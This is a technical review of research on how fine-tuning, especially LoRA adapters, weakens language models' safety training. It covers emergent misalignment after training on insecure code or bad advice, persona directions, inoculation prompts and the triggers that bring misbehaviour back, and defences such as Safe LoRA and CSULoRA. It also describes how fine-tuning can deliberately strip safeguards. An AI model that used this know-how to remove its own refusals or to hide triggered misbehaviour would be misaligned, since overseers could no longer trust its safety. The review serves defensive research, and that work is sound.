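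The training data can matter as much as the settings. Kim and colleagues found that a model trained on 15,000 examples from a third instruction dataset, ORCA, answered none of the harmful requests and scored higher on the general test than the model trained on Dolly. They also found that ORCA's similarity to safety training data was too slight to explain the result.

Fraser and colleagues kept the Dolly and Alpaca questions but trained Llama-3.2-1B on answers it had written itself. The model became only slightly more harmful than it was originally, and remained far less harmful than after training on the datasets' own answers. LoRA and the other mechanics of training were the same in both cases, so they cannot account for most of the damage. The model's own answers probably do less damage because it already gives them a high probability, which leaves little error to correct and produces a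 smaller *BA*. However, a developer who wants to teach a model something new can't rely on answers it would already give.

### Is a small module safer than full fine-tuning?

It is not yet known whether full fine-tuning or LoRA better preserves the base model's safety training, because these studies do not compare the two methods at equal task performance. The published rates do not answer the question either. Llama-2-7B-Chat reached 16.1% after full fine-tuning on Alpaca and 23.7% after LoRA at rank 16, but these figures come from different groups that used different judges and training settings. Neither figure comes with a matching score for how well the model learned the task.

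The most direct comparison between LoRA and training every weight comes from *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026). It reports that training models on another model's responses made them easier to jailbreak, although the training was meant to help them resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards. The researchers suspected LoRA, so they trained every weight of Gemma-2-2B instead, at a lower learning rate, and safety still declined. No learning rate they tried produced an overall improvement. This suggests that LoRA was not the cause, but it doesn't show which method does less damage for the same gain in skill.

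There is better evidence on how small modules compare with each other. Taraghi and colleagues found that LoRA and (IA)³ were generally safer than prompt tuning and its variant P-tuning, which both train vectors in the prompt. (IA)³ was also the most consistent, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points in its safety changes, compared with 10.9 for P-tuning. The largest drops in safety came from prompt-based methods on Mistral.

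Prompt-based methods did the most harm here, even though they change none of the weights inside the network. The number of base weights a method leaves unchanged is therefore a poor guide to how much of the base's behaviour it preserves. The comparison is limited because the researchers gave each method the same learning rates and numbers of passes instead of training each until it reached the same task score. They removed 19 models whose conversational ability had collapsed, but the remaining models could still differ in how much they had learned.

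A fair test would tune each method separately, choose runs with equal accuracy on the task, and then compare their refusal rates over several seeds. If both methods used the same learning rate, LoRA could look safer only because it had learned less.

### Can a developer freeze the weights that produce refusals?

If refusals came from a few identifiable weights, a developer could freeze those and train the rest. Some research suggests that they do. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), Wei and colleagues traced safety behaviour to sparse regions of the weights. Taraghi and colleagues also cite a finding that Gemma-7B's safety-related neurons are concentrated in its first and last layers, while those of Llama-2 and Mistral are mainly in deeper layers. They suggest this may be why Gemma was more fragile.

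But LoRA already freezes every weight in the base, including any that are critical for safety, and refusals still weaken. In the toy example, freezing the right weights preserves the +2.0 but doesn't stop other weights from contributing the −2.5. Even if deleting certain weights breaks refusal, preserving them may not be enough to maintain it when the rest of the computation changes.

Fine-tuning can also be used to remove safeguards deliberately. *Safety Anchor* studies this case and finds that restricting internal changes gives little protection, because large models contain redundant pathways. Ordinary training can also damage safeguards by accident, since it can change behaviour through any pathway the developer has not restricted.

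Full fine-tuning may also leave more of the safety training in place than the refusal rate suggests. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration in LLMs Fine-Tuned* reports that fine-tuned models keep much the same pattern of errors around harmful content whatever the training method. The paper interprets this to mean that safety behaviour moves to less influential parts of the weight space rather than being erased. A LoRA module that has not been folded into the base leaves the base weights unchanged. The safety behaviour could therefore be restored, but this does not protect people who use the model before then.

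### Why safety scores need capability scores

Most of these results depend on an automatic judge that labels each reply safe or unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) show how such labels can mislead when training has damaged a model's ability to write. They trained LoRA modules on four tasks with checkable answers, and for each model and task chose the run with the highest accuracy, as a developer probably would. They then asked each model 1,840 unsafe questions and had Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, judge the replies. The table gives the percentage of replies it labelled harmful.

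| Training task | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| School mathematics | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science questions with reasoning | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| Multiple-choice science | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| Yes/no reading questions | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

Task accuracy rose in all sixteen cases. The harmful rate rose in eleven and fell in five. Most of the increases were under three points, far smaller than those in the Alpaca experiments. The two large increases, for the Qwen models trained on multiple-choice science, are largely measurement error.

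Those models had learned to reply with a single letter, and they often did so even when asked an unsafe question. When the researchers examined one such version of Qwen3-4B, they found that Llama Guard had labelled many of its one-letter replies unsafe, although a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. The model had lost the ability to respond sensibly, and the classifier, which was probably trained on few replies like these, misclassified that as a loss of safety.

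The same fault can make a model look safer under a different test. Suppose it replies "C" to a request for help with fraud. Kim and colleagues mainly counted a reply as safe if it contained a phrase from a list of typical refusals, so "C" would count as unsafe. Fraser and colleagues used a judge that checks whether the reply gives substantial help with the request, which would make "C" safe. Either way, the model did not recognise the request as harmful and decline it. A model that tries to help but can no longer give usable instructions would also look safer to such a judge, and the danger could return if later training restored its skill.

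A safety score can also stay flat while the model gets much worse at its task. Bach and Tran trained Llama models on common-sense questions with LoRA at several ranks. Average accuracy was 66.8% at rank 16 and 50.8% at rank 32, but the models answered 0.19% of the harmful requests at both ranks.

Even when a model's replies are coherent, safety tests can lead to opposite conclusions. For Llama-3.2-1B trained on Alpaca, Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness fell between the first and fifth passes through the training data, while compliance with unsafe requests mostly rose. This can happen because a model may answer a dangerous question with harmless general information, which counts as compliance but not as harm. Results also depend on which questions are used. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful rate was well below its original level on one set of unsafe questions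 and above it on another.

These findings weaken any claim that rests on one judge and one set of questions, whether the claim is that safety training was damaged or that it survived, but they don't account for the whole effect. Training on Alpaca teaches models to write full answers, so incoherence is a less likely cause of the increases found with that dataset, and several groups using different judges have measured those increases. The June 2026 study covers only English, LoRA modules and models of up to 8 billion weights, so its milder results may not hold for other methods or larger models.

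Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing training settings by accuracy on the real task and reporting a measure of coherence with every safety score. Their measure is perplexity, which is high when another language model predicts the text poorly. For a module that only answers multiple-choice questions, they suggest rewriting the safety questions in that format, so that a one-letter reply shows the model's choice.

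## Does training fewer weights make broad misbehaviour more likely?

Training fewer weights made broad misbehaviour more likely in one model family with one kind of training data. In *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security flaws. LoRA produced more misaligned answers on unrelated subjects than full fine-tuning did, and low ranks produced more than high ones. But full fine-tuning on harmful medical advice caused far more misbehaviour than LoRA had caused with the code. Results from other models also don't support a general rule that small modules are riskier.

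### How narrow training spreads

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 and published a later version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. When asked about subjects unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and suggested violence as a way to make money. This differs from a model no longer refusing harmful requests, because the users had not asked for anything harmful.

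The standard test has eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would wish for. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on the eight questions Betley and colleagues had selected, but 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, trained with a rank-32 LoRA, reached 4.7%.

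Betley and colleagues also ran two controls, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One used secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither control caused broad misalignment in the original tests. The insecure code alone therefore didn't explain the effect, and it seemed to matter that the assistant had slipped in flaws users hadn't asked for.

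*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues showed in 2025 that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to cause emergent misalignment. In a model whose vectors have 5,120 entries, a rank-1 adapter on one square matrix has 10,240 weights. Turner and colleagues trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and encouragement of extreme sports, and found emergent misalignment in models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They also produced it with full fine-tuning, in models of up to 14 billion weights. Emergent misalignment can therefore arise whether few or all of the weights are trained, and only a comparison on the same data can show whether training fewer makes it more likely.

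### The same data with two methods

Drake and Eberstadt made that comparison with Betley's code. They kept the data, prompt format and starting weights the same, and trained either a rank-32 LoRA on every linear layer or all the model's weights. They did this for the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, with four random seeds for each combination. They then sampled 800 answers to the eight questions from each model. The table gives the percentage of all answers that were misaligned. The medical results come from single runs.

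| Training data and method | Pretrained model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, LoRA | 1.84 | 3.41 |
| Insecure code, full fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Bad medical advice, full fine-tuning | 21.25 | 22.12 |
| Good medical advice, full fine-tuning | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Out of 800 answers, 3.41% is about 27 and 0.34% is about 3. These rates are low, but noise from the judge alone is unlikely to explain them. The LoRA rate for the instruction-tuned model was 3.3 percentage points higher than that of a matching model trained on secure code (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 6.3). For full fine-tuning, the difference was 0.2 points, and the interval included zero.

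Drake and Eberstadt did not train with LoRA on bad medical advice, so the table has no row for that combination. Their results show that full fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment, but not whether LoRA would have caused more or less of it on the same advice.

In another series, with one run per rank, the misaligned share fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. The overall drop is large, but the differences between neighbouring ranks may be partly due to chance, since rank 32 gave 5.1% here but averaged 3.4% over the four seeds. Models with 7 and 14 billion weights stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, so in this family the effect of rank appeared only in the largest model.

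**Learning rates.** The LoRA runs used half the learning rate of the full fine-tuning runs, whereas Thinking Machines found that LoRA does best at about ten times the rate. The gap is smaller than it looks. Drake and Eberstadt used a variant of LoRA that multiplies *BA* by α/√*r*, which here is

$$\frac{64}{\sqrt{32}} \approx 11.3$$

With Thinking Machines' settings, the factor at this rank would be 1. The larger factor partly makes up for the lower learning rate. Drake and Eberstadt also tried full fine-tuning with three learning rates and one to three passes through the data, and at most 1.6% of the coherent prose answers were misaligned. A badly chosen rate therefore probably doesn't explain why full fine-tuning scored so low. But they compared fixed recipes instead of choosing runs that had learned to write insecure code equally well.

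After training on code, the models often answered questions about other subjects with code, and such answers rarely count as misaligned. Higher-rank models did this more, which could make misalignment appear to fall as rank rises. But when the researchers counted only coherent prose answers, the misalignment rate still fell from 15.8% at rank 1 to 3.1% at rank 64. They also asked a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder model to reason before answering, which raised the share of prose answers to about 90%. Only 4 of its 243 coherent prose answers were misaligned.

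### The persona direction

To see what the two methods changed inside the model, Drake and Eberstadt looked for a direction in its activations, the vectors that pass between layers. They averaged the activations on misaligned answers, did the same for aligned answers, and took the difference. Scaled to length one, this is the *persona direction*:

$$\hat{P} = \frac{\bar{h}_{misaligned} - \bar{h}_{aligned}}{\lVert \bar{h}_{misaligned} - \bar{h}_{aligned} \rVert}$$

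They then measured Δ, the change that fine-tuning made to the model's average activations on a fixed set of prompts, and compared its direction with that of the persona:

$$\cos(\Delta, \hat{P}) = \frac{\Delta \cdot \hat{P}}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The cosine is positive when fine-tuning moved the activations towards the persona and negative when it moved them away. On insecure code, it was +0.17 at rank 1, +0.11 at rank 32, +0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

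These cosines are small because most of the change from fine-tuning lies outside the persona direction. At a cosine of +0.17, that direction accounts for 0.17², or about 3%, of the squared length of the change. However, 0.17 is far larger than the cosine typical of two unrelated directions in 5,120 dimensions, which is about 0.014 in absolute value.

Drake and Eberstadt stress that full fine-tuning gave a negative value, while no LoRA rank did. They take this as evidence that full fine-tuning isn't just LoRA at a very high rank, which the intruder dimensions that LoRA adds had already suggested. But the negative value is little evidence about misalignment, because full fine-tuning moved the model the same way whether or not the code was dangerous. Over four seeds, it averaged −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code. Only the positive values for LoRA were specific to insecure code,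 and those may be somewhat inflated because the researchers estimated the persona direction from the misaligned answers of LoRA-trained models.

There is better evidence that such directions affect behaviour. Drake and Eberstadt took the model trained on bad medical advice and removed its own persona direction from the activations in some layers as it answered. The share of misaligned answers fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction made no difference. Adding a persona direction to a model that had never trained on harmful data raised its share of misaligned answers to 2.8%, compared with 1.1% for random directions.

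Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI had found similar directions in GPT-4o (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates activations into many features, and looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They named the one with the strongest effect on misalignment "toxic persona", and could adjust it to cause misaligned answers in the original model or suppress them in the fine-tuned ones. They also produced emergent misalignment by reinforcement learning, where the only signal was a grader's score for wrong answers. A score carries so little information that it could hardly teach a whole new pattern of behaviour, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training draws on one already in the model.

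Nadaf tested this by extracting directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. Adding these directions to the original model raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 45.4%.

The persona does not correspond to a single direction, however. Drake and Eberstadt estimated a direction for each of four harmful datasets and corrected for the directions in which all activations vary most. The pairwise cosines between the four datasets' directions then ranged from 0.03 to 0.27, so the directions were largely separate but had a small part in common.

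### Why spare capacity might matter

Drake and Eberstadt attribute the effect of rank to a shortcut. Moving the activations along the persona direction makes insecure code more likely, which reduces the training error. A low-rank adapter can make only a few changes, so training favours this one, which takes little capacity, even though it also affects answers about everything else. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn something specific to code, after which the shortcut no longer reduces the error.

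They tested this by pushing activations along the persona direction and measuring how the error on the training data changed. Before training, the slope on insecure code was −0.52, meaning that a push towards the persona lowered the error. The slope for a random direction was about zero. After full fine-tuning, the persona slope was −0.004, so the shortcut no longer helped, as the account predicts. However, the slope on secure code was −0.37 before training, so most of the initial benefit seems to come from something both kinds of code share, with only the rest specific to insecurity.

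Two other explanations had less support. The fully fine-tuned model might have first adopted the persona and then suppressed it, but the misaligned share never exceeded 0.75% at any of eight checkpoints during training. The model might also have avoided the persona because full fine-tuning changed its weights more. But when the researchers penalised distance from the original weights, the model stopped writing insecure code and broad misalignment still stayed at or below about 1%.

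Medical advice needs a further assumption, since full fine-tuning on it caused broad misalignment despite ample capacity. Drake and Eberstadt propose that bad advice already lies close to general misbehaviour in the model's representations, so that learning one brings in the other at any rank. Their direct measure of this distance barely separated medical advice from code. They rely instead on the size of the error slope after full fine-tuning:

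| Training data | Size of slope after full fine-tuning | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The order matches perfectly, but four items would match by chance one time in 24, and each row comes from a single seed. The measure also requires a finished model, so a developer could not use it to screen data before paying for the training run.

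Soligo and colleagues (2026) had already argued that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than narrow misalignment because it gives a lower training error. Their explanation doesn't rely on a particular training method. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule on one harmful dataset. They found no strong run that kept better broad alignment at a similar or lower training error. There is therefore little evidence that adjusting the schedule avoids the problem, though the experiment didn't vary rank as Drake and Eberstadt did.

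### Does the contrast hold in other models?

GPT-4o is the clearest counterexample. Wang and colleagues trained it on insecure code, using what Drake and Eberstadt describe as full fine-tuning, and it became broadly misaligned, whereas Qwen2.5-32B did not. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that insecure code lies closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure that distance, so the explanation makes the result fit the theory without testing the theory. Even if the explanation is right, a developer still couldn't know in advance whether full fine-tuning would be safer for a new model.

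LoRA doesn't reliably cause the effect either. Domingues and colleagues trained eight other open models, with 4 to 70 billion weights, using the same rank, scaling, learning rate and number of passes as Drake and Eberstadt. After training on insecure code, the models averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, meaning fewer than one answer in 200 was misaligned. Prompt format may explain part of the difference. When Drake and Eberstadt switched from plain text to Qwen's normal chat format, their misalignment rate with LoRA fell from 4.8% to 2.1%.

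In the study by Domingues and colleagues, models differed greatly in their susceptibility to all 13 datasets, with no clear relation to size. One of the newest, Qwen3.8-27B, hardly changed, possibly because its design let the adapters reach the attention matrices in only 16 of its 64 layers. If so, where an adapter acts may matter as much as how many weights it has. Each model was trained only once on each dataset, and the study did not include full fine-tuning.

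Other results are just as uneven:

- Nadaf found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after the educational version, which is supposed to be harmless.
- Google's Gemma-2-27B learned to write about twice as much insecure code in Drake and Eberstadt's own runs, but its broad misalignment was only 1.7%, compared with 0.5% for the control, a difference that was not statistically significant.
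- Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, obtained strong effects with LoRA in models of 7 to 14 billion weights by training on harmful advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries. Misbehaviour spread easily to new subjects but less easily to new kinds of request.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) also compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, but at 14 billion weights and with openly harmful text. Their comparison therefore doesn't test the case in which Drake and Eberstadt saw a difference, and the evidence for that difference still comes from one model family.

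Nor do low scores on eight questions prove that a model is unharmed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. They report each change as a share of the possible increase, where *r* is the rate before training and *r*′ the rate after:

$$\frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

The models that averaged 0.00 after training on insecure code scored 0.18 for discrimination. For a model that had discriminated in 10% of its answers before training, a score of 0.18 would mean about 26% afterwards. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B could have caused similar changes that the eight questions missed.

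### Inoculation and its triggers

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment without changing the rank. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes *inoculation*, in which the developer adds text to the training prompts that requests or explains the unwanted behaviour, then leaves that text out when the model is in use. If a prompt asks for insecure code, an obedient assistant would write it anyway, so training on that code is less likely to change how the model behaves in general.

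Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a security exercise the user had requested, and trained Qwen2.5-32B on it with LoRA. Misaligned answers from the instruction-tuned model fell from 4.75% to 0%, and those from the pretrained model from 4.3% to 1.0%. The instruction-tuned model also wrote more coherent code, and less of that code was insecure. Each figure comes from a single training run.

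Those tests did not include the training text, and Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment can return when the prompt contains something similar to it. They trained GPT-4.1 on the educational version of the insecure code, which works much like Drake and Eberstadt's inoculation. The model was almost never misaligned on the ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt said the user was preparing class materials. In the same test, only 0.3% of GPT-4o's answers were misaligned.

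The trigger doesn't have to mean the same thing as the training text. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Most of the resulting models nearly always gave their name as Hitler with that instruction, and rarely or never without it. Some also did so when told *never* to adopt an unexpected character. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the prompts that bring back the most misbehaviour produce activations closest to those from the training text. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests a newer variant that ties the behaviour to an invented word, and every prompt containing that word raised misalignment.

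This is a particular problem for task modules, because a module normally runs on the kind of prompt it trained on. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on a mix of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversation, without inoculation. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, but the share was 22.3% when a system prompt asked for answers as a Python string. A coding assistant would receive such instructions all the time, so its developer would have to test it with realistic coding prompts to notice the problem.

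### Steering away from the persona

It might seem safer to block the persona direction itself during training. Drake and Eberstadt tried this in two ways, with opposite results.

With LoRA on insecure code, they removed the persona component from the activations at every training step and then tested the model without this intervention. If *h* is an activation vector, the operation is

$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{P})\,\hat{P}$$

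Misaligned answers fell to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% after removing a random direction instead. The model still learned to write insecure code, and did so almost as often. This result also comes from a single run.

In the other experiment, they fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on bad medical advice and subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction throughout. Misaligned answers rose from 24.2% to 49.7%, averaged over three seeds. When they subtracted random directions instead, the rate was 15.5% to 19.4%.

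Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model has to move 1 unit along the persona direction to fit the medical data. If the researchers subtract 3 units during training, the model has to learn to move 4 units to fit the data equally well. When they stop subtracting, all 4 units remain.

They conclude that blocking the direction works for covertly harmful data and can backfire for openly harmful data. But their two experiments also differed in blocking method, model size and fine-tuning method. The blocking method seems a more likely cause of the different results than the data. Training can compensate for a fixed subtraction along the direction, but not for removing the component, which sets it to zero whatever the model learns.

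Nadaf's results support this reading. Nadaf trained LoRA adapters on openly harmful advice while removing four persona directions from the activations in several layers, and misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was trained on, so the intervention may have prevented it from learning the task rather than stopped the misbehaviour from spreading beyond it. Running both operations on the same model and data would show which explanation is right.

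## Can a module be trained or corrected so that safety survives?

In tests on mostly small models, several methods bring an adapted model's refusals close to their original level while keeping most of what the adapter learned. But when other groups reran the same methods, they often measured much smaller benefits. The protection also fails if the person who trains the module works against it.

Some of these methods change how a module trains, some correct a finished adapter, and others keep safety training in a separate module. A developer who downloads someone else's adapter usually cannot access its training data and so can only correct the weights.

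### Changing the training

The simplest defence is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the task data. Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026), in *You Snooze, You Lose*, trained adapters for eight professional fields with and without these refusals. Adding them cut the success rate of harmful prompts from 71.4% to 2.0%. Answers to ordinary questions stayed about 88% similar to those of the adapter trained without refusals.

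Larger datasets need more safety examples. In *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), adding ten safety examples to a set of 100 harmful ones cut the share of harmful requests that Llama-2-7B-Chat failed to refuse from 95.8% to 1.2%. Adding ten to Alpaca's 50,000 examples cut the share only from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Bach and Tran need no safety data. Before choosing each token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, or logit. Their method penalises changes to the logits of a few words common in refusals, such as "I" and "cannot":

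$$L = L_{task} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k}\left(\ell^{\,base}_{t,k} - \ell^{\,adapted}_{t,k}\right)^2$$

Here ℓ<sub>t,k</sub> is the logit of refusal word *k* at position *t* of a training example with *T* tokens, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the base model's logits as well makes each training step about a third slower.

After training on Alpaca at rank 16, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses 2.9% of the time with a penalty on "I" and 23.7% of the time with plain LoRA. At rank 32, common-sense accuracy collapsed to 50.8% with plain LoRA, but the penalty kept it at 67.5%. At rank 16, where plain LoRA had trained normally, the penalty improved accuracy by only one point.

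Penalising changes to randomly chosen words also made the model safer, so the benefit doesn't depend entirely on refusal words. Bach and Tran are unsure why this works. One possible reason is that all the logits come from the same final vector, so holding a few steady limits how far that vector can move. The penalty applies only to the training examples, so its effect has to carry over to harmful requests the model never saw. Bach and Tran used a larger λ for high-risk datasets, so a developer has to know in advance how risky the data is.

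AlignGuard-LoRA (Das et al., 2025) penalises drift in the weights instead of the logits. It estimates which weight changes would affect the model's alignment and discourages them during training. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested it with the recommended settings on data with 5% harmful examples, and it did not help. Llama-3.2-3B failed to refuse 71.5% of harmful requests, compared with 60.6% after plain LoRA. SaLoRA, which adds a fixed safety module and chooses the adapter's starting values to suit the task, reduced the rate to 40.6% on that model but raised it from 48.9% to 54.6% on Gemma-3-4B.

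Inoculation is also a training-time defence, but it targets broad misbehaviour instead of lost refusals.

### Projecting an adapter onto a safe subspace

Safe LoRA corrects a finished adapter without any data or further training. Hsu and colleagues start from two versions of the same model, one with safety training and one without, such as Meta's chat and base releases of Llama. For each weight matrix, they take the difference:

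$$V = W_{aligned} - W_{unaligned}$$

They treat the directions in *V* as the ones that matter for safety. The part of an adapter's update Δ*W* that lies along these directions is *C*Δ*W*, where

$$C = V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$$

*C* is a *projection* that maps each column of the update Δ*W* to the nearest point in the space spanned by *V*'s columns. Projecting every layer could remove much of what the adapter learned, so Safe LoRA replaces Δ*W* with *C*Δ*W* only in layers where the two point in clearly different directions, meaning their cosine similarity is below a threshold τ.

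For example, suppose a layer has one input and two outputs, so each weight matrix is a column of two numbers. Suppose also that safety training changed the weights by *V* = (3, 4) and that τ is 0.35.

1. *V*<sup>⊤</sup>*V* is 3² + 4² = 25, so

$$C = \frac{1}{25}\begin{pmatrix}9&12\\12&16\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.36&0.48\\0.48&0.64\end{pmatrix}$$

2. An adapter with the update (2, 1) has the projection (1.2, 1.6). The cosine between them is 0.89, so Safe LoRA leaves the update alone.
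3. An adapter with the update (2, −1) has the projection (0.24, 0.32). The cosine is only 0.18, so Safe LoRA replaces the update with its projection. The part it discards, (1.76, −1.32), is at right angles to *V*.

The second adapter loses 82% of its length. If the discarded part contained the new skill, the skill is gone too.

The example also shows a weakness in the theory. An adapter with the update (−3, −4) would exactly undo the safety training. But the update lies along the same line as *V*, so it equals its own projection, the cosine between the two is 1, and Safe LoRA leaves it unchanged. The method measures whether an update uses the same directions as safety training, but not whether it strengthens or reverses that training.

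Full-size matrices pose another difficulty. If *V* is square and has an inverse, its columns span the whole space, so *C* is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues got different results with this formula than with plain LoRA, so their *V* may have lacked an inverse, or rounding errors may have affected the calculation.

They mostly used a faster version, *VV*<sup>⊤</sup> divided by the overall magnitude of *V*, which takes about 9 milliseconds per layer instead of 2 seconds. This version also rescales the update, so it is not a true projection. In the example, it would turn (2, −1) into (1.2, 1.6), five times the exact result. With larger matrices, it gives more weight to the directions that safety training changed most.

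Despite these problems, Safe LoRA's published results are good. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Safe LoRA changed 7 of the 64 adapted matrices, and the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse fell from 45.5% to 8.8%. The model's summary score dropped from 50.7% to 49.8%, still far above the original model's 34%. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Safe LoRA had to change about 35% of the adapted matrices, and the share of harmful requests not refused fell from 20.6% to 10.3%.

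In another test, the adapter was trained only on harmful examples, and Safe LoRA changed every layer. The model then failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests, the same as before training, and its general score was 6.34 out of 10, compared with 6.31 before training. These results would be expected if the correction had erased almost the whole adapter. That is the right outcome for harmful data, but the test doesn't show whether Safe LoRA can preserve a useful skill.

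### Shrinking instead of cutting

CSULoRA, by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, also starts from the difference *V* but makes a gentler correction. It keeps only the strongest directions of *V*, enough to account for 95% of its *energy* (the sum of its squared entries), so the safe subspace is less likely to fill the whole space. The correction is also based on both the input directions an update responds to and the output directions it changes.

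This divides each update into four blocks. One lies in the safe subspace on both sides, two lie in it on one side only, and the last lies outside it on both. CSULoRA keeps the first block in full and multiplies each of the others by

$$\gamma_b = \frac{1}{1 + E_b / E_{ref}}, \qquad E_{ref} = E_{safe} + 0.05\,E_{total}$$

where *E*<sub>b</sub> is the block's energy and *E*<sub>safe</sub> is that of the first block. Suppose the first block has an energy of 1, the two mixed blocks have 1 and 2, and the outside block has 6. The reference energy is 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5. CSULoRA then keeps 60% and 43% of the mixed blocks and 20% of the outside one. A block that is small compared with the first would keep nearly all its strength, and no block can shrink below 1/21 of its original size. Finally, the method compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

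Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained two models on 20,000 examples of following detailed instructions, including 1,000 harmful ones. With CSULoRA, Llama-3.2-3B failed to refuse 1.7% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than before training, and kept 60% of the improvement in instruction-following that plain LoRA gave it. Gemma-3-4B failed to refuse 1.4% and had a higher task score than it did with plain LoRA.

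Like Safe LoRA, CSULoRA does not distinguish an update from its opposite. An update that exactly reverses safety training falls mostly in the first block, which the method keeps in full. The researchers describe their subspace as a proxy that may include changes unrelated to safety, and offer no formal guarantee.

### Deleting layers and translating weights

*Safe Pruning LoRA* (Ao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) deletes suspicious layers of an adapter instead of correcting them. The method, SPLoRA, measures how far each layer's update lies from its projection, adjusts that distance for the spread across layers, and removes the ten highest-scoring layers. When applied to Llama-2-7B-Chat trained on summaries and harmful examples, it reduced the share of harmful requests the model failed to refuse from 25.3% to 6.9%, while the summary score hardly changed.

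Ao and colleagues also tried replacing the ten layers with their projections, which gave a rate of 6.7%, about the same as deleting them. This suggests that most of the benefit comes from removing the original updates in those layers rather than from the projections. Deleting 20 layers gave a rate of 8.6%, so deleting more did not make the model safer.

Safe Delta, which Lu and colleagues published in 2025, works on the whole change in weights after fine-tuning. It estimates how much the change has reduced safety and adds a correction meant to limit that reduction while preserving the new skill.

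Arazzi and colleagues argue that no fixed correction can suit every adapter. For each of eight fields, they compared an adapter trained with safety data to one trained without it, and took the difference as the correction that field needed. The average cosine between the corrections for different fields was only 0.028, so the correction for a medical adapter had little in common with the one for a legal adapter. This result is a stronger objection to adding one fixed safety vector than to projection, which can keep many directions at once. The researchers acknowledge that their measurement doesn't rule out a correction that covers several fields.

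Their alternative, NeWTral, trains a network to translate the weights of an unsafe adapter into those of a safe one. The training data consists of adapter pairs, one with safety training and one without. The system combines two translators:

$$W_{corrected} = (1-g)\,T_{careful}(W) + g\,T_{aggressive}(W)$$

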